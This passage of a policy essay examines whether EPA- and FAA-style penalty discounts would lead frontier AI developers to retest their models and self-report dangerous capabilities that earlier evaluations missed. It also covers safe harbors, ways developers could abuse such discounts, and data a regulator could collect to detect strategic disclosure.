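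Both conditions reflect a reasonable concern that authorities shouldn't reward companies for doing what the law already demands. But a regulator can't easily tell how well a developer ran a compulsory test, so a reward could still influence how carefully the developer runs it. The FAA requires large airlines to search for problems and then waives the penalty for what they find, and this approach suits AI better. A regulator could offer part of the discount for a miss found in a compulsory retest and more for one found by going beyond the legal minimum. That would work only if the law stated the minimum precisely, for example as a token budget and a list of methods, and somebody would have to keep updating it.

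### A lone developer has nobody to race

A developer that misjudged its own model has no accomplice who might confess first, but evaluators, employees and independent researchers may disclose the missed capability before it does. They have no need to hurry, because they face no penalty. They still raise the chance of outside detection, and if that chance were 40%, the developer in the example would find it worthwhile to look for missed capabilities under EPA's terms.

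Researchers need legal protection before they can play this part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet its conditions. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes similar protections for security researchers who report weaknesses responsibly.

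Employees are better placed than researchers to know that a rating is wrong, but the law may not protect them if they report it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, while a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. An engineer who thinks the original test was too weak may therefore have nothing illegal to report. Legal protection may not be enough either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests when the company certified parts of its 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

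Copying EPA's condition that a company must report before a third party does would also give developers a reason to keep evaluators out, since an evaluator with generous access could find the miss first and the developer would lose its discount. The regulator could instead treat the finding as the developer's own if the developer reported it within a fixed time of hearing about it. The Justice Department already does something similar when an employee reports to prosecutors before the company does. The regulator would learn little from the developer's report, since the evaluator was going to publish anyway, but developers would be more willing to let evaluators in.

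### Finding and correcting a missed capability

The FAA's waiver only has to give pilots a reason to fill in a form about a mistake they already know they made. A developer has to pay for tests before it has anything to report, and a waiver for reports doesn't cover the cost of tests that find nothing.

It is also harder to say when a developer should have known. A pilot should have been aware of an altitude that the instruments were displaying. But if an outside institute publishes evidence that larger token budgets raise scores on cyber tests, it is less clear whether every developer with an older model should have known that its own rating was suspect. If a regulator decided that they should have, many reports would be late before anyone had run a test. The regulator would do better to specify what developers must retest after such a publication, and by when.

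The EPA normally expects a company to correct a violation within 60 days, and the FAA expects an airline to stop the violation immediately. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can meet these deadlines by adding filters, limiting who may use the model or withdrawing it. The capability is still in the weights, but outsiders have much less access to it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it without filters and train it further. The developer can't recall the copies, so a rule that required correction would exclude it from leniency. It would then have less reason to report, although the people who maintain vulnerable software would badly need the warning. The rule could instead require steps that still help, such as asking download sites to remove the model, privately giving defenders the details, and delaying the next release. Bommasani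 and colleagues suggest that sites hosting models could publish usage figures for them, which would also help a regulator estimate how far a dangerous model had spread.

Forgiving a miss of this kind is riskier, because publishing the weights after a careless test can do damage that no later report undoes. The regulator should therefore probably refuse a discount to developers that do this. It would receive fewer reports, but a late report on a published model is worth less than a careful test before publication.

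EPA's exclusion of dangerous violations would also fit AI badly. AI capability thresholds exist to identify danger, so copying the exclusion literally could rule out leniency for every miss that mattered. An AI rule could instead exclude only cases where someone had already used the model to cause serious harm, or where the developer knew about the capability when it reported the low rating.

### How developers could abuse a discount

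Under one possible rule combining these adjustments, the regulator would always take back the gain from the violation. It would waive 50% of the gravity penalty for a prompt report, 75% if the developer found the miss through its own planned retest, and 95% if its original test had also met the standard of its time. In the worked example, the developer would owe €26 million, €16 million or €8 million respectively. The percentages are illustrative. Earlier in that example, a careless first test was unprofitable with a 75% discount but profitable with a 93% discount, so the regulator would reserve the largest discount for developers whose first test met the standard.

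The rule is meant to prevent developers from testing weakly, selling the model and counting on forgiveness later. A careless developer in the example would owe at least €8 million more than a careful one. But the regulator would have to judge the quality of a test months afterwards, when testing methods may have changed. It would need the old model, the test logs, the token budget and preferably a positive control. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks to examine a model and often get only days, so it would be hard for them to judge an old test as well. The rule also gives careless developers less reason than careful ones to look for missed capabilities, although they are the most likely to have missed some.

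A developer could also discover the miss in the second month, keep selling the model without safeguards and report in the sixth. Taking back the gain removes the profit from waiting, but the two sides could disagree widely about the amount. If the developer only postponed €10 million of spending on safeguards by six months, it saved about €0.3 million at 6% interest. If adding the safeguards would have delayed the release by a month, and the model earned €20 million a month, the gain could be as much as €20 million. A regulator might use a fixed formula, such as a share of the model's revenue, which would be easier to apply but often wrong.

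A deadline that starts when any tester has reason to suspect a miss also limits delay. But it discourages testers from writing down their doubts and pushes developers to report before they understand a result. The marker would ease the second problem by letting a developer file a short notice within 21 days of a suspicious score, then take another 60 days to rerun the test on the old model. Markers would have to expire, or a developer could file vague notices about all its models and confirm them only when an outsider was about to publish.

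Partial disclosure is harder to prevent. A developer might report that its model is good at cyberattacks but omit a worrying result in biology, or report one model and leave out two others it had similarly tested. The regulator could require the developer to list every dangerous-capability test on its current models, withdraw the discount if the list was incomplete, and seek a harsher penalty for whatever the developer left out. The Antitrust Division seeks harsher penalties in this way when companies conceal a second cartel.

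The difficulty is checking that the list is complete, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem". Of the four levels of audit they propose, only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception, and the top two are not yet feasible. They suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power so that auditors can spot unexplained use. That may work for training a large model, but at the UK AI Security Institute's prices a serious cyber test costs a few thousand dollars, too little to notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions. They also suggest rewards for whistleblowers, which seem more promising here because the people who ran a test know that it took place.

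A full list also requires developers that test more to hand over more information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to disclose publicly could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. Giving the list only to the regulator would limit the damage to a developer's reputation and keep details of biological tests away from people who might misuse them, although the regulator could still conclude that the developer's practices were inadequate.

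Trivial reports are probably the least serious abuse, because so few leading developers could file them. EPA hears from about 500 companies a year, and an AI regulator might hear from a dozen. The larger risk is that a developer reports harmless misses to look cooperative and gets less scrutiny, as Stafford feared with hazardous waste. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to start with narrow criteria for reportable incidents and review them as reports come in, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports.

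For missed capabilities, a narrow criterion could be that the corrected score crosses a threshold. Developers would report smaller corrections in routine updates, which would earn no discount. The regulator would then learn late that a model had moved from well below a threshold to just under it, when an early warning would be useful. A developer would also have a reason to stop a retest as the score approached the threshold. The regulator could reduce both problems by requiring developers to state in routine updates whether scores were still rising when the test ended.

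### Proposals for AI so far

Two prominent proposals use the term "safe harbor", but neither sets out a discount for developers that find their own mistakes. Brundage and colleagues define safe harbor provisions in their glossary much as EPA would, as reduced penalties or immunity for organizations that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. But their recommendation would protect the auditors and researchers who test AI systems. Companies couldn't sue these testers or suspend their accounts for authorized testing, as long as they tested in good faith under disclosed rules, reported responsibly, and didn't steal or misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this by contract without waiting for a law.

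The proposal is conditional because Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. They are even more wary of laws that would shield developers from liability in return for steps such as submitting to an audit, which they discuss in a footnote. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that best practices couldn't have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would give companies "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone else worse off.

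A discount on a regulator's penalty is narrower than a liability shield, since people harmed by the model could still sue. But the warning applies to it too, because a developer might get a 95% discount for a superficial retest that found only the miss everybody already suspected. The discount would have to depend on how strong the retest was. In the earlier model, private claims can also make looking unprofitable even if the regulator waives its entire penalty, so keeping those claims intact can discourage developers from looking. One compromise would be to bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove their case by other means.

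In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues also reserve their safe harbor for independent researchers, and they add a footnote to distinguish it from proposals that would protect developers. They come closer to leniency when they discuss a system for reporting harmful incidents. People often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with bad reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting works better when the reporter shares the regulator's interest in the problem, or when the law adds a safe harbor or another incentive. They also note that a company can report accurately only if it is equipped to detect the event, which for a missed capability means having run the tests.

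They also suggest that a developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. This would reward a strong first test, but it is a poor fit for missed capabilities because even an excellent test goes out of date when methods improve. The exemption would remove the duty to report from the developers most likely to notice that their tests were out of date.

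Brundage and colleagues' plans for audits offer a more useful idea for a developer's decision whether to look for missed capabilities. They propose that an audit's conclusions should state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A regulator could treat a rating below a threshold the same way. If testing methods improved substantially, the rating would expire, and the developer would have to retest the model or add the safeguards.

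If ratings expired, a developer in the example that didn't retest would have to spend €10 million on safeguards, so it would pay €0.5 million for new tests even without a discount. But if the tests revealed a miss, it might hide the result and renew the rating. With a 20% chance of detection and no leniency, concealing would cost an expected €27 million and reporting €56 million, including the safeguards. On EPA's terms, reporting would cost €16 million or €26 million, so the developer would report. The discount would only have to get the developer to report, because the expiry rule would already have got it to test. The main weakness is that someone has to decide when methods have improved enough for ratings to expire, and developers would lobby against every expiry.

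### Data that would separate searching from strategic disclosure

If self-reports rose after a regulator introduced leniency, developers might be testing harder, but they might also be reporting misses they already knew about, or testing less before release and so having more misses to report. The regulator could distinguish these explanations with data that no AI authority is currently known to collect.

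The most informative figure would be the number of retests that found nothing. A developer that really searches will mostly find that its old ratings were right. If one retest in ten reveals a miss, a developer that reports three misses should have run about thirty retests, but one that reports three misses from three retests probably knew where to look. The regulator would also need the token budget and positive-control results for each retest, because a developer could otherwise fill its records with low-effort tests that were unlikely to find anything.

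Outside evaluators could provide a second measure by retesting a random sample of older models, whether or not their developers had reported anything. Suppose they examine 40 models and find eight misses, of which the developers had reported two. Developers are then reporting about a quarter of the misses. A count of reports can't reveal that share, as the aviation programs have found. Together, the two measures would point to different explanations:

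| What developers do after the rule starts | Retests that find nothing | Share of misses reported | Misses per model in the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search harder | Rises | Rises | About the same |
| Confess only what they already knew | About the same | Rises | About the same |
| Test less before release | About the same | Could go either way | Rises |

To help identify strategic disclosure in individual cases, the regulator could compare the date of a developer's report with the date of the first suspicious score in its logs, and with events such as an evaluator's notice, a journalist's inquiry or the release of a newer model. Reports that repeatedly arrived just before someone else's publication, or just after the old model stopped earning money, would suggest that developers were timing their disclosures. Developers would have to deposit a copy of their logs, or a tamper-evident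 digital fingerprint, when each test ended so that they couldn't edit the logs later without detection.

With so few developers, the results would take years to become convincing. An increase from two reported misses in eight to four in eight could easily be chance. The regulator could learn faster by choosing half of the older models by lot, announcing that evaluators would retest them in six months, and seeing whether their developers retested those models more than the others. If they did, the threat of detection makes developers look for missed capabilities. Varying the discount by lot would test leniency itself, but courts might object to penalties set by lottery. Introducing the discount for cyber capabilities a year before biological ones would be easier to defend, though the comparison would be weaker because the two kinds of test improve at different speeds.
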